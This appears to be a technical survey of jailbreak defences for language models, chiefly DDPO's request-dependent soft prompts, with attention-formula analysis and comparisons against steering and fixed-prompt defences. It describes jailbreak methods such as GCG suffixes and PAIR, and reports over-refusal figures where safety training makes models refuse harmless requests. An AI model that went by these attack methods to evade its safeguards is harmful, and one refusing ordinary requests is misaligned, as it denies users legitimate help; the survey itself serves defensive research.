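# Input-dependent soft prompts in intermediate layers as a jailbreak defence, and whether weakly aligned models benefit most

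## Jailbreaks, refusals and soft prompts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Most defences either retrain the model or add text to the request. A newer proposal leaves the model's weights unchanged and inserts a small learned vector, a list of numbers, among the values the model computes partway through processing. Obidov, Yu and colleagues built a defence of this kind, DDPO, in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026). It uses a small network to compute a new vector for each request. They report that DDPO blocked nearly all the attacks they tried and outperformed earlier defences, particularly on models with weak safety training. The question is whether such a vector can stop jailbreaks, and whether it helps most where safety training was weakest.

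### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector from a stored table (the token's embedding) and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every position in the sequence. In models with seven or eight billion weights, a common size in research on these defences, a hidden state typically has about 4,000 numbers.

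Inside each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions. For each position, the model scores how relevant other positions are and mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Anything inserted in the sequence can therefore affect only the positions after it. The last token of a request comes after all the others, so its hidden state can carry information about the whole request.

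After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Sysformer*, write this step as softmax(Wz), where z is that vector, W is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. It generates refusals the same way as any other answer. A defence works if it makes the opening words of a refusal likely after harmful requests and leaves the probabilities after harmless ones largely unchanged.

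### Safety training and jailbreaks

After pretraining, the first stage of training, a model has only been trained to predict text and has little tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested the pretrained version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised, and got harmful answers to 65.5% of them.

Developers add refusal in a later stage. In the simplest form they collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the weights until the refusal becomes the likely continuation. They usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not end up refusing everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the quantity to minimise, which in simplified notation is:

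L = α · L(harmful) + (1 − α) · L(harmless)

The first term is large when the model gives the refusals a low probability, and the second is large when it gives the helpful answers a low probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Other methods train on pairs of better and worse answers, or on a reward, but are meant to produce the same behaviour.

This formula doesn't specify which part of a request should trigger the refusal. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, where the harmless phrase "create a video" appears in the same training example as a refusal. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep the rest. An "uncensored" version of Llama-3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before safety training. After training with α = 1, meaning no harmless examples,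 it refused all of them. With α = 0.2, it still refused 71%. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it is the main drawback of making a model more cautious.

Safety training also leaves gaps that jailbreaks exploit to get harmful requests answered. Some attackers write role-play scenarios by hand. Others use optimisation to find a suffix, often gibberish to a human reader, that makes a compliant answer more likely. A third approach has a second language model write and revise the attack, which saves human effort and requires no access to the target's weights. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to 2026, sorts attacks into six families, which also cover images, less common languages and the written-out reasoning of newer models.

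Current models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked across every domain tested cost $58. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the likely cost above $14,000. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100% of the time, and that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, though one model took 40 times as much expert effort as another released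 six months apart from it. These figures don't measure the effect of refusal training alone, since developers may also put filters and monitors around a model.

In this report, a weakly aligned model is one that, without an added defence, often complies with harmful requests, either when a user asks plainly or only under attack. Obidov and colleagues tested models of both kinds. Openchat-3.5 gave harmful answers to 63% of plain harmful requests. Vicuna-13B did so for only 3% of plain requests, but for 80% of human-written jailbreaks.

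### Weights, text and hidden states

A defender can intervene in three places. The most thorough option is to change the model's weights through further safety training, but this takes computing power and can damage the model's other abilities.

The text of the prompt is easier to change. Most chat systems place a system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model, before the user's request. A defender can add a warning there or attach a few extra words to the request itself. Sharma and colleagues note that such instructions are laborious to write by hand, use up part of the model's limited context, and can leak to users.

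Changing a model's hidden states requires access to its internals while it runs, which developers and anyone hosting an open-weight model have. The simplest method, steering, replaces a hidden state h with h + s·v, where v is a chosen vector and s sets the strength. Nguyen and colleagues obtain v by averaging the hidden states for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Adding this "refusal direction" makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to comply.

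The success of such a crude operation suggests that refusal is represented fairly simply in the hidden states. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises the evidence. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. Later studies found a more complicated structure. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Zhao's group also found that the hidden states may still encode a request's harmfulness after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. This is encouraging for a defence like DDPO, which computes its vector from a hidden state, because the information it needs may survive the attack.

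DDPO adds a new position to the sequence and leaves the existing hidden states unchanged, so its vector can influence the answer only through attention in later layers. In this respect it belongs with soft prompts, not with steering as just described.

### From prefix-tuning to P-tuning v2

A hard prompt consists of real tokens, such as a written instruction. A soft prompt is one or more learned vectors that a developer places in the model's sequence as if they were tokens, although they match no word. Finding the best hard prompt means searching through a huge number of token combinations. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) explains that soft prompts turn this search into a continuous problem, so a developer can use gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to adjust the vectors and improve the output. The model's own weights stay frozen during this training.

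*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) puts trainable vectors in front of the input at every layer, where later positions can attend to them like "virtual tokens". It was designed as a lightweight substitute for fine-tuning, with no safety purpose. One task was to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence, scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references. With GPT-2 Medium, a prefix with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model scored 69.7, against 68.2 for full fine-tuning. When the vectors were trained only at the input layer and the frozen model computed everything above, the best score was 62.2.

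Li and Liang also tried placing the vectors between the input and the output. The best version scored 67.9, slightly below the prefix. Their explanation is that vectors after the input can change only how the model processes the output, while a prefix can also change how it processes the input. DDPO has the same restriction because it places its vector after the request.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified the method by keeping only the vectors at the input layer. On a set of language-understanding tasks, this matched full fine-tuning once the model, Google's T5, reached 11 billion parameters, but it fell behind on smaller models. A five-vector prompt for the 11-billion-parameter model has 20,480 trainable numbers. Lester and colleagues largely could not interpret the learned vectors, so a developer cannot check a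 soft prompt by reading it the way they would read a written instruction.

In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) returned to learned vectors at every layer, arguing that an input-layer prompt has too few trainable parameters and affects the output too indirectly. On a yes-or-no question task, RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) scored 86.9 with full fine-tuning, 62.3 with an input-layer prompt and 84.8 with prompts at every layer. Across models of roughly 300 million to 10 billion parameters, the method generally performed about as well as fine-tuning while training 0.1 to 3% as many parameters. Liu and colleagues called the method "not conceptually novel", and their main contribution was to show how widely the existing idea could be applied.

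Their test of depth is more relevant to jailbreak defence. They added the same number of prompts to different layers of the 24-layer BERT-large, and later layers always gave better results than earlier ones. On one task, prompts in layers 17 to 24 alone performed almost as well as prompts in every layer. This supports placing a vector well inside a model, but only by analogy, because the tasks involved labelling text, not deciding whether to answer.

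In all three methods, the learned vectors are the same for every input within a task, so a defence built this way is a fixed prompt. An input-dependent soft prompt is computed from the request it accompanies. In a partial precedent from 2020, which Li and Liang mention, Subramani and colleagues optimised a separate vector for each sentence so that a frozen model would reproduce that sentence. Running a new optimisation for every user would be impractical for a defence, so DDPO uses a generator, a small trained network that turns a hidden state into a prompt in one pass.

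### Measuring a defence

Obidov and colleagues rely mainly on two measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is better. The benign pass rate is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers helpfully, so higher is better. In one such request, a student who "bombed" a test asks for help apologising to a professor. Sharma and colleagues instead use the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

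Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the model refuses 90 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. The refusal gap is 90 − 20 = 70 percentage points. If the model fully answers every request it doesn't refuse, the attack success rate is 10% and the benign pass rate is 80%. The table compares this model with two useless ones.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Attack success rate | Benign pass rate | Refusal gap |
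|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 90 | 20 | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, and some defences come close to producing such a model. When Xue and colleagues trained the uncensored Llama-3 on refusals plus a standard set of harmless examples, its attack success rate on three benchmarks fell from 80–86% to 0–1.4%. But it also refused 96% of school maths questions, though it had refused none before the training. Defensive prompts can fail in the same way. In tests by Obidov and colleagues, a fixed text suffix called RPO cut Vicuna's average attack success rate from 35% to 3%, but also cut its benign pass rate from 91% to 12%.

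A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request often doesn't answer it fully either, and its response can be useless. Whether such a response counts as a successful attack depends on the judge. Xue and colleagues search the response for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none. Nguyen and colleagues use a separate model, LlamaGuard-3-8B, to assess the response. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

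The refusal gap is zero for a model that refuses everything, but it can be similar for models with opposite faults. On one benchmark, Sharma and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat with a standard system prompt refused all the harmful requests and 70% of the harmless ones, a gap of 30 points. Zephyr-7B, which has had little safety training, refused 33% of the harmful requests and 7% of the harmless ones, a gap of 27. A defence could widen Llama's gap only by making it refuse fewer harmless requests, while nearly all the room to widen Zephyr's lies in refusing more harmful ones.

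## What an added vector can change in a frozen model

A soft prompt acts only through attention, so a short calculation gives the exact size of its influence within a single layer. It also shows what a vector in the sequence cannot do, however well a developer trains it.

### One extra position in an attention head

Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights. Consider one head while the model processes one position in its answer. From that position's hidden state the head computes a query vector q. From the hidden state of every position it can draw on, numbered 1 to n, it computes a key vector k and a value vector v. The score of position j is the match between query and key, aⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors:

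wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)]

old output = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Now insert one more position, with score b and value vector u. Its exponential joins the sum in the denominator, so the new position receives this share of the attention:

λ = exp(b) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ) + exp(b)]

Every other weight shrinks from wⱼ to (1 − λ)wⱼ, which gives

new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × u

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derived this identity for prefix-tuning, where λ is the combined share of all the prefix vectors. The identity holds for a vector anywhere in the sequence that the current position can attend to.

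Suppose three content tokens (the ordinary tokens of the conversation) score 1, 0 and 0, and the added position scores 2. The exponentials are about 2.72, 1, 1 and 7.39, so λ is 7.39/12.11, or about 0.61.

| Position | Score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content token 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Content token 2 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Content token 3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Added position | 2 | none | 0.61 |

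The first content token has about 2.7 times the weight of each of the others, with or without the added position. The added position takes most of the attention, but the head still divides the rest in the same proportions.

Suppose the head outputs a single number, and positive numbers push the model towards refusing. If the old output is −0.58 and u is 1, the new output is 0.39 × (−0.58) + 0.61 × 1, or about 0.38, so the head now pushes the model towards refusing instead of away from it. In a real model the output is a vector, and each layer has dozens of heads that contribute to the result, each with its own λ and u.

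Both b and u are computed from the same inserted vector by frozen key and value matrices, so training has to find a vector that receives attention and also contributes something useful. In Llama-style models, only the vector's direction affects its score, because these models rescale every hidden state to a standard size before computing the keys.

### Dilution in long inputs

λ depends on how the added score compares with all the content scores together. With 1,000 content tokens that each score 0, an added score of 2 gives λ = 7.39/1,007.39, or about 0.007. In the one-number example, the output would move only from −0.58 to −0.57. The added position would need exp(b) = 1,000, or a score of about 6.9, to receive half the attention. Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens raises the required score by another 2.3.

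The added position's share of attention depends on the content tokens' scores as well as their number. A single content token with a score of 6.9 takes about as much attention as 1,000 tokens with a score of 0. The answer's tokens also count as content, so the added position's share tends to fall as the model writes. This matters less for a refusal, which usually begins within the first few words.

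This dilution follows from the formula, but nobody has measured it as a failure of a particular defence, and Obidov and colleagues do not break down DDPO's results by request length. Training might also compensate for it. A generator could learn to produce vectors with higher scores for long requests if the hidden state it receives contains information about length.

Adding more vectors is another possible remedy. Ten vectors with equal scores together take as much attention as one vector with a score 2.3 higher. Obidov and colleagues tried this and found no consistent gain. Going from one vector to ten lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-2 from 1.40% to 0.39%, but raised it on Vicuna from 0.68% to 0.97%. A shortage of attention was apparently not the main problem on their test prompts, though rates this low left little room for improvement.

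### What a prefix cannot do

The same algebra limits what a prefix can do. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) points out that a prefix scales a head's attention to every content token by the same factor, 1 − λ, so it cannot change which content token the head attends to most. If "tomato" attends most to "salad" in some sentence, no prefix in that layer can change this.

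A prefix vector also has the same value vector u for every input, so it can pull the head's output towards only one fixed point, and the input affects only how far the output moves. A longer prefix provides several such points, which the head can mix in different proportions, but Petrov and colleagues found that the proportions hardly changed from one input to the next. They suspect that attracting attention conflicts with supplying a useful value, and each vector has to do both.

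Full fine-tuning has neither restriction, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Within a single layer, a prefix is therefore strictly less expressive than fine-tuning, which can change the output in ways that no prefix can.

Petrov and colleagues checked this on very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained one with a single layer and a single attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. When they tried to adapt it to descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% and a prefix reached 0%. The trained head attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

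Prefixes did much better when the model already had the required skill. Another small transformer learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two) without any signal for which one to perform. It got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to 90–98%, depending on the task.

A 40-layer version could also combine two known skills, sorting the digits and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a new task, counting how often each digit appeared. To check whether the prefix had too few trainable numbers, Petrov and colleagues compared it with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small low-rank additions to its weight matrices. In a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable numbers reached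 0%.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, came to a similar conclusion by treating a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. A soft prompt of six vectors made such a network predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 optimally, and it did better than any sequence of six real tokens. When each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, no soft prompt they trained gave optimal predictions, but changing the weights could.

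These are toy tasks, and both groups caution that large models may behave differently. If the pattern holds, a prompt can select or combine abilities that a model already has but is unlikely to give it new ones. This limit matters less for producing a refusal, since almost any chat model can already give a stock one. Recognising when to refuse is harder. If no layer of the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, the model lacks the ability that the prompt would need to select.

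Soft prompts can produce a wider range of outputs than written prompts of the same length. Petrov and colleagues prove that a transformer can exist in which a single vector, placed before a one-token input, specifies any mapping from input tokens to output tokens. A single vocabulary token in that position could select at most as many mappings as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Real models aren't built this way, but the researchers also found a wider range in LLaMA-7B. They got 24,426 different completions by trying each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens as the first token, and 46,812 by varying one vector in the same position, without an exhaustive search.

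### Later layers

The limit on reordering attention applies only within the layer that a prefix enters. The output of that layer is the input to the next one, where it changes the queries and keys and therefore the attention scores. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with the rest of the network removed. In the second layer, the score that position i gives to position j becomes a weighted sum of four terms:

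- a constant
- a term that depends only on i
- a term that depends only on j
- the original score

The term that depends on j can change how position i ranks the content. But the prefix cannot create a new interaction between i and j, whereas fine-tuning can, by changing the matrix that matches queries with keys. Petrov and colleagues' proof does not extend to a whole network, for which they conclude only that prefix-tuning "appears to be less expressive" than fine-tuning.

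Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, agree that prefix-tuning performs poorly in large models, and it consistently did worse than LoRA in their tests. But they dispute that this is because prefixes cannot redirect attention, since prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns they measured in such models. They attribute the poor performance to the trade-off in the formula. When λ is large, the prefix overwhelms the input, and when λ is small, the prefix has little effect. Long inputs and long chains of written reasoning reduce λ.

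Their remedy takes the learned part out of the competition for attention and adds it to the head's output:

new output = old output + φ(q)M

M is a learned matrix and φ is a fixed function of the query q. On average across six tests with few training examples, this method beat prefix-tuning by 29.4 percentage points and LoRA by 8.1.

The two groups disagree only about why prefixes perform badly. Both accept the formula, and Petrov and colleagues had already derived the effect on later layers. The improvement fits Wang and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, because a full matrix can also represent many more changes than a short prefix. None of their tests involved jailbreaks, so the trade-off is a plausible but untested weakness of soft-prompt defences.

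### When the vector depends on the request

DDPO computes its vector from the request and places it after the request, so only some of the limits on prefixes apply to it.

The formula for the new output holds for any u, including one that depends on the input. So in the first layer after injection, a position in the answer still divides its attention among the request's tokens in the original proportions.

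The direction is no longer fixed, because u now varies from request to request. However, the generator that Obidov and colleagues used has 512 internal units, so its vectors can vary in at most 512 dimensions, while the hidden states have around 4,000. DDPO also computes the vector only once per request, so it stays the same throughout the answer.

Because the vector follows the request, it leaves the hidden states of the request's tokens unchanged. In the simplified two-layer model, the second-layer score that an answer position gives to request token j therefore becomes

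new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × mⱼ

where mⱼ is the score that token j would receive if u supplied the query. The second term differs between tokens, so the vector can redirect the answer's attention to different parts of the request.

The argument about fixed directions weakens further after the first layer. Later layers update the added vector's hidden state using information from the input, so by the second layer even a fixed vector placed after the input partly depends on it. Petrov and colleagues state that, for this reason, their result does not cover soft prompts placed after the input, and they leave open whether such prompts are more expressive than prefixes. Their work does not show that a vector like DDPO's is unable to do what a defence requires.

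The generator receives a hidden state and learns during training which requests should lead to a refusal, so the frozen model may not have to make that distinction itself. Its task would then be easier, because it would only have to refuse after some vectors and answer normally after others, rather than apply a general safety instruction to each request. If DDPO works like this, it resembles a classifier connected to a refusal switch. This is an interpretation, since Obidov and colleagues do not analyse what their vectors represent.

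The vector is also present when the request is harmless, and it always takes some attention because the exponential in softmax is never zero. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the related geometric point that LoRA starts from exactly the original model, while prefix-tuning has no such starting point. For harmless requests, DDPO's generator has to learn vectors that either attract little attention or contribute little to the output when they attract more.

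### Why depth matters

Prompts at the input layer often perform worse than deeper ones, even though they can affect every later layer. In *Late Prompt Tuning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue that this is because the training signal loses much of its information about the task on the long path back to the prompt. The signal starts at the model's output, where an error measure compares the model's answer with the correct one, and passes backwards through the layers. Moving the prompt closer to the output shortens this path but leaves fewer layers for the prompt to affect.

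To test this, they inserted a soft prompt at different depths of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer model for classifying text. On two tasks, sorting questions by type and judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose as the prompt moved deeper, peaked at layers 12 to 14, and then fell. They also compared training speed with the prompt at layers 1, 13 and 24, and training was fastest at layer 13.

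This seems to conflict with *P-Tuning v2*, in which prompts in later layers always gave better results. But the prompts in that experiment occupied several layers at once, so a prompt near the output was not acting alone.

Liu and colleagues then added a generator, which computed the prompt from the hidden states at the layer where it entered. They tested the variants on ten classification tasks with full training sets:

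| Method | Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Input-layer prompt | 21,000 | 84.9 |
| Input-layer prompt with 256 vectors | 262,000 | 86.7 |
| Late fixed prompt | 21,000 | 87.9 |
| Late prompt generated from one hidden state | 792,000 | 90.1 |
| Late prompt generated from all hidden states | 263,000 | 90.4–90.6 |
| LoRA | 788,000 | 92.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 355 million | 92.4 |

The effect of depth is clear, since the late fixed prompt gained 3.0 points over the input-layer prompt with the same number of trained values. Generating the prompt from one hidden state added another 2.2 points but required training almost 38 times as many values, which makes the effect of input dependence harder to isolate.

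Parameter count alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The 256-vector input-layer prompt had about as many trained parameters as the smaller generators but scored almost four points lower. However, that prompt was also at the wrong depth, and the comparison doesn't include a fixed prompt of similar size at a late layer. LoRA beat the one-state generator by 2.2 points with about the same number of trained parameters, which fits Petrov and colleagues' finding that changing weights uses parameters more efficiently.

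Late prompts had their largest advantage when data was scarce. With 100 training examples per task, they scored 12.4 points higher than an input-layer prompt and 5.0 points higher than full fine-tuning. They also trained twice as fast as full fine-tuning and used 56.6% less memory, because the training signal can stop at the injection layer. The advantage with little data is relevant to jailbreak defence, where a developer may have few examples of a new attack. DDPO's training set included only 50 jailbreak prompts.

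When Liu and colleagues moved the generator that read a single hidden state beyond layer 14, it lost much of its accuracy, while those that pooled all the hidden states lost less. They think a single state omits too much of the input. DDPO also reads one state, and it injects its vector 62% to 81% of the way through the model, at a layer it selects by comparing harmful and harmless requests. It still performed well, possibly because deciding to refuse requires less detail about the request than the classification tasks did. The models also differ, since each position in RoBERTa can attend to text on both sides of it.

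### Editing hidden states directly

Steering edits existing hidden states instead of adding a position. Its simplest form uses one setting for both harmful and harmless requests, as with a fixed prompt. Three recent defences make the edit depend on the input.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SafeInt*, train such an edit, which they call SafeIntervention. They first found that a simple classifier could tell jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests apart with over 95% accuracy from about the tenth layer onwards. At layer 12 they then replace the hidden state h with

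h + Uᵀ(f(h) − Uh)

The matrix U picks out a small set of directions, f is a learned linear function, and Uᵀ converts the result back to the full space. The edit overwrites the part of h that lies along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training moves the representations of jailbreaks towards those of plain harmful requests, which the model already tends to refuse, and penalises changes to the representations of other requests. On 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, the success rate of GCG, an attack that optimises a suffix, fell from 90% to 0%.

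Activation Boundary Defense starts from a different observation. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, examined more than 30,000 prompts and found that jailbreaks tend to push hidden states outside the region where the model recognises harm. Their defence pulls extreme values back. It replaces a value x in the hidden state with

μ + A · tanh(B(x − μ))

where μ is the average for that layer, and A and B set how strongly the defence compresses values far from it. Ordinary values barely change. An automated search chooses A, B and the layers to edit, mostly in the first half of the model. They report an average defence success rate (the share of attacks that fail) above 98%. On Vicuna-7B, however, the defence stopped only 44% of attacks by AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts automatically, up from 6% without it. They say the method works less well on under-aligned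 models because the boundary between safe and unsafe regions is less clear there. A defence that restores a model's own safety behaviour depends on how much of that behaviour the model has.

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) monitors attention entropy instead of using a target direction or region. Entropy is high when a head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. As the model writes, TERM compares the current entropy with its level at the end of the prompt and accumulates the difference into a control signal C. It then multiplies the change that one layer makes to recent hidden states by 1 − βC, where β sets the sensitivity and this factor cannot fall below −1. A small C leaves the layer's contribution almost intact, while a large one shrinks or reverses it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average defence success rate over seven attacks rose from 38.14% to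 97.00%, with 1.43% over-refusal. The gain varied widely between models, and on Qwen3-8B the rate rose only from 66.71% to 68.43%.

### How close a generated prompt comes to steering

Rearranging the attention formula makes the similarity with steering explicit:

new output = old output + λ × (u − old output)

In the first layer after injection, an added vector steers every head's output towards u, with strength λ. If u depends on the request, this is a form of input-dependent steering. He and colleagues used the same reasoning to connect prefix-tuning with adapters, small trained networks that add a correction to a model's hidden states. The main difference in their formula is that, in prefix-tuning, attention scales the correction by λ and shrinks the original output to compensate.

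SafeIntervention also subtracts part of the old state and moves the state towards a learned target. It replaces the state fully along its chosen directions, equivalent to λ = 1, and leaves the other directions unchanged, whereas an added vector applies the same λ to every direction in a head's output, though λ differs between heads.

The resemblance weakens after that layer. A steering edit changes existing hidden states, and the model then computes the rest as usual. An added vector stays in the sequence as an extra position, which later layers update and all subsequent tokens can attend to. Unlike an edit, it cannot change the hidden states of a request that comes before it.

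The two also differ in how a developer controls their strength. TERM adjusts its intervention for each token the model generates. DDPO fixes the vector at the start, but its strength varies because each new token has a different query and therefore a different λ. The developer can influence λ only indirectly, by training the vector to attract attention. With ordinary steering, the developer chooses the strength s directly, so adding s·v shifts a hidden state by the same amount after ten tokens as after 10,000.

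## Defences that add the same prompt to every request

Papers on input-dependent prompts usually compare them with three defences from 2024 that learn one prompt and add it to every request. Prompt Adversarial Tuning learns a short text that goes before the request, Robust Prompt Optimization learns one that goes after it, and Directed Representation Optimization learns vectors that go before it. All three leave the model's weights unchanged and add their prompt at the input layer.

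### Learning a text prompt against attacks

The two text-based defences use a method from the GCG attack to search among real tokens. The method uses gradients to shortlist promising replacement tokens for each position in the prompt, then tries a random batch of replacements and keeps the one that reduces the error most. GCG uses this search to make a harmful answer more likely, but it can also be used to make a refusal more likely.

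Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, train an attack and a defence against each other. The model receives a defensive prefix, a harmful request and an attack suffix, and each round of training has two steps:

1. Change the suffix to make a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", more likely.
2. Change the prefix to make a refusal more likely, while keeping helpful answers to harmless questions likely.

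The second step minimises

L = (1 − α) · L(harmful) + α · L(harmless)

This has the same form as the safety-training formula, except that α weights the harmless examples and training updates only the prefix. Mo and colleagues trained a 15-token prefix for 100 rounds on 100 questions that people had typed into Bing and 25 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions.

Tests of the prefix covered GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and an attack that shows the model examples of harmful answers. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model rewrites the request. With the prefix, the average attack success rate fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. Vicuna's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed (51.2 to 50.9). A prefix trained on two Vicuna models also cut PAIR's success rate on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 63% to 5%.

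The attackers in these tests didn't know the prefix. When Mo and colleagues let them optimise their attacks against it, GCG succeeded 23% of the time and AutoDAN 37% of the time on Vicuna-7B.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, instead prepare their suffix for the strongest of several attacks. For a harmful request x, an attack A and a suffix s, training alternates between two problems:

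choose A to minimise −log p(harmful answer | A(x), s)

choose s to minimise −log p(refusal | A(x), s)

They call this a minimax problem because the defender prepares for the attacker's best move. They trained a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B for 500 steps, reselecting the attack every 50 steps from GCG, PAIR and a popular hand-written role-play prompt. Unlike Mo and colleagues, they did not train on harmless requests.

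On the benchmark JailbreakBench, the suffix reduced PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B. On Vicuna, it reduced the hand-written jailbreak prompt's success rate only from 79% to 70%, although training had included that prompt. Rephrasing the request instead lowered the rate to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's limited safety training made it less responsive to the suffix. On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the suffix reduced the average success rate on Vicuna from 48.0% to 29.6%, and four of the six attacks had not been used in training.

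Zhou and colleagues also present a proof that their objective improves robustness to unseen attacks. However, their formula for this case evaluates the defended model only on the training attacks and uses the undefended model for the new ones, so it gives no guarantee about how the defended model handles new attacks.

### Conflicting results for the same defence

Obidov and colleagues later measured an average attack success rate of 21.26% with Prompt Adversarial Tuning on Vicuna-13B, about twelve times the 1.8% that Mo and colleagues reported for Vicuna-7B. The main results in the two papers share two attacks, GCG and PAIR, and one model, Llama-2-7B. The table gives success rates without and with the prefix.

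| Model and attack | Mo and colleagues | Obidov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7B / 13B), GCG | 92% → 1% | 40% → 25% |
| Vicuna (7B / 13B), PAIR | 79% → 1% | 73% → 47% |
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 36% → 0% | 12% → 10% |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 60% → 1% | 4% → 5% |

Model size can't fully explain the gap, because the results also conflict for Llama-2-7B. The choice of attacks explains part of it. Obidov and colleagues included human-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 77% of the time on Vicuna despite the prefix. But without them the average success rate is still 14%, and the results for GCG and PAIR also differ.

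The papers may also count success differently, since Obidov and colleagues don't name their judge. For PAIR and TAP, Mo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the response 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. For the other attacks they looked for stock refusal phrases, and their list includes "Hello" and "It seems", which could also appear in a harmful answer. Both rules could lower the measured success rate.

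They also don't give the training settings for the earlier defences or say whether the attackers could optimise against each one. If the attackers could, GCG's 25% on Vicuna would be close to the 23% that Mo and colleagues found in their own test with such attackers.

The MMLU scores suggest another cause, since that test involves no attacks and no judge of harm. Both papers put undefended Llama-2-7B at about 50%. With the prefix, the model scored 50.2% in the tests by Mo and colleagues and 38.1% in those by Obidov and colleagues. The discrepancy is larger for the suffix from Robust Prompt Optimization. Vicuna-13B's score fell from 50% to 49% in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, but from 55% to 26% in those by Obidov and colleagues, which is roughly what guessing among four options would give.

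The prompts that Obidov and colleagues tested therefore probably differed from the originals, either in how they were trained or in how they were inserted into the model. The papers don't give enough detail to confirm this or to determine how much each possible cause contributed to the gap. Until someone repeats the comparison with the original prompts, 21.26% is weak evidence about the best that a fixed prefix can do.

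### What ordinary safety prompts do inside a model

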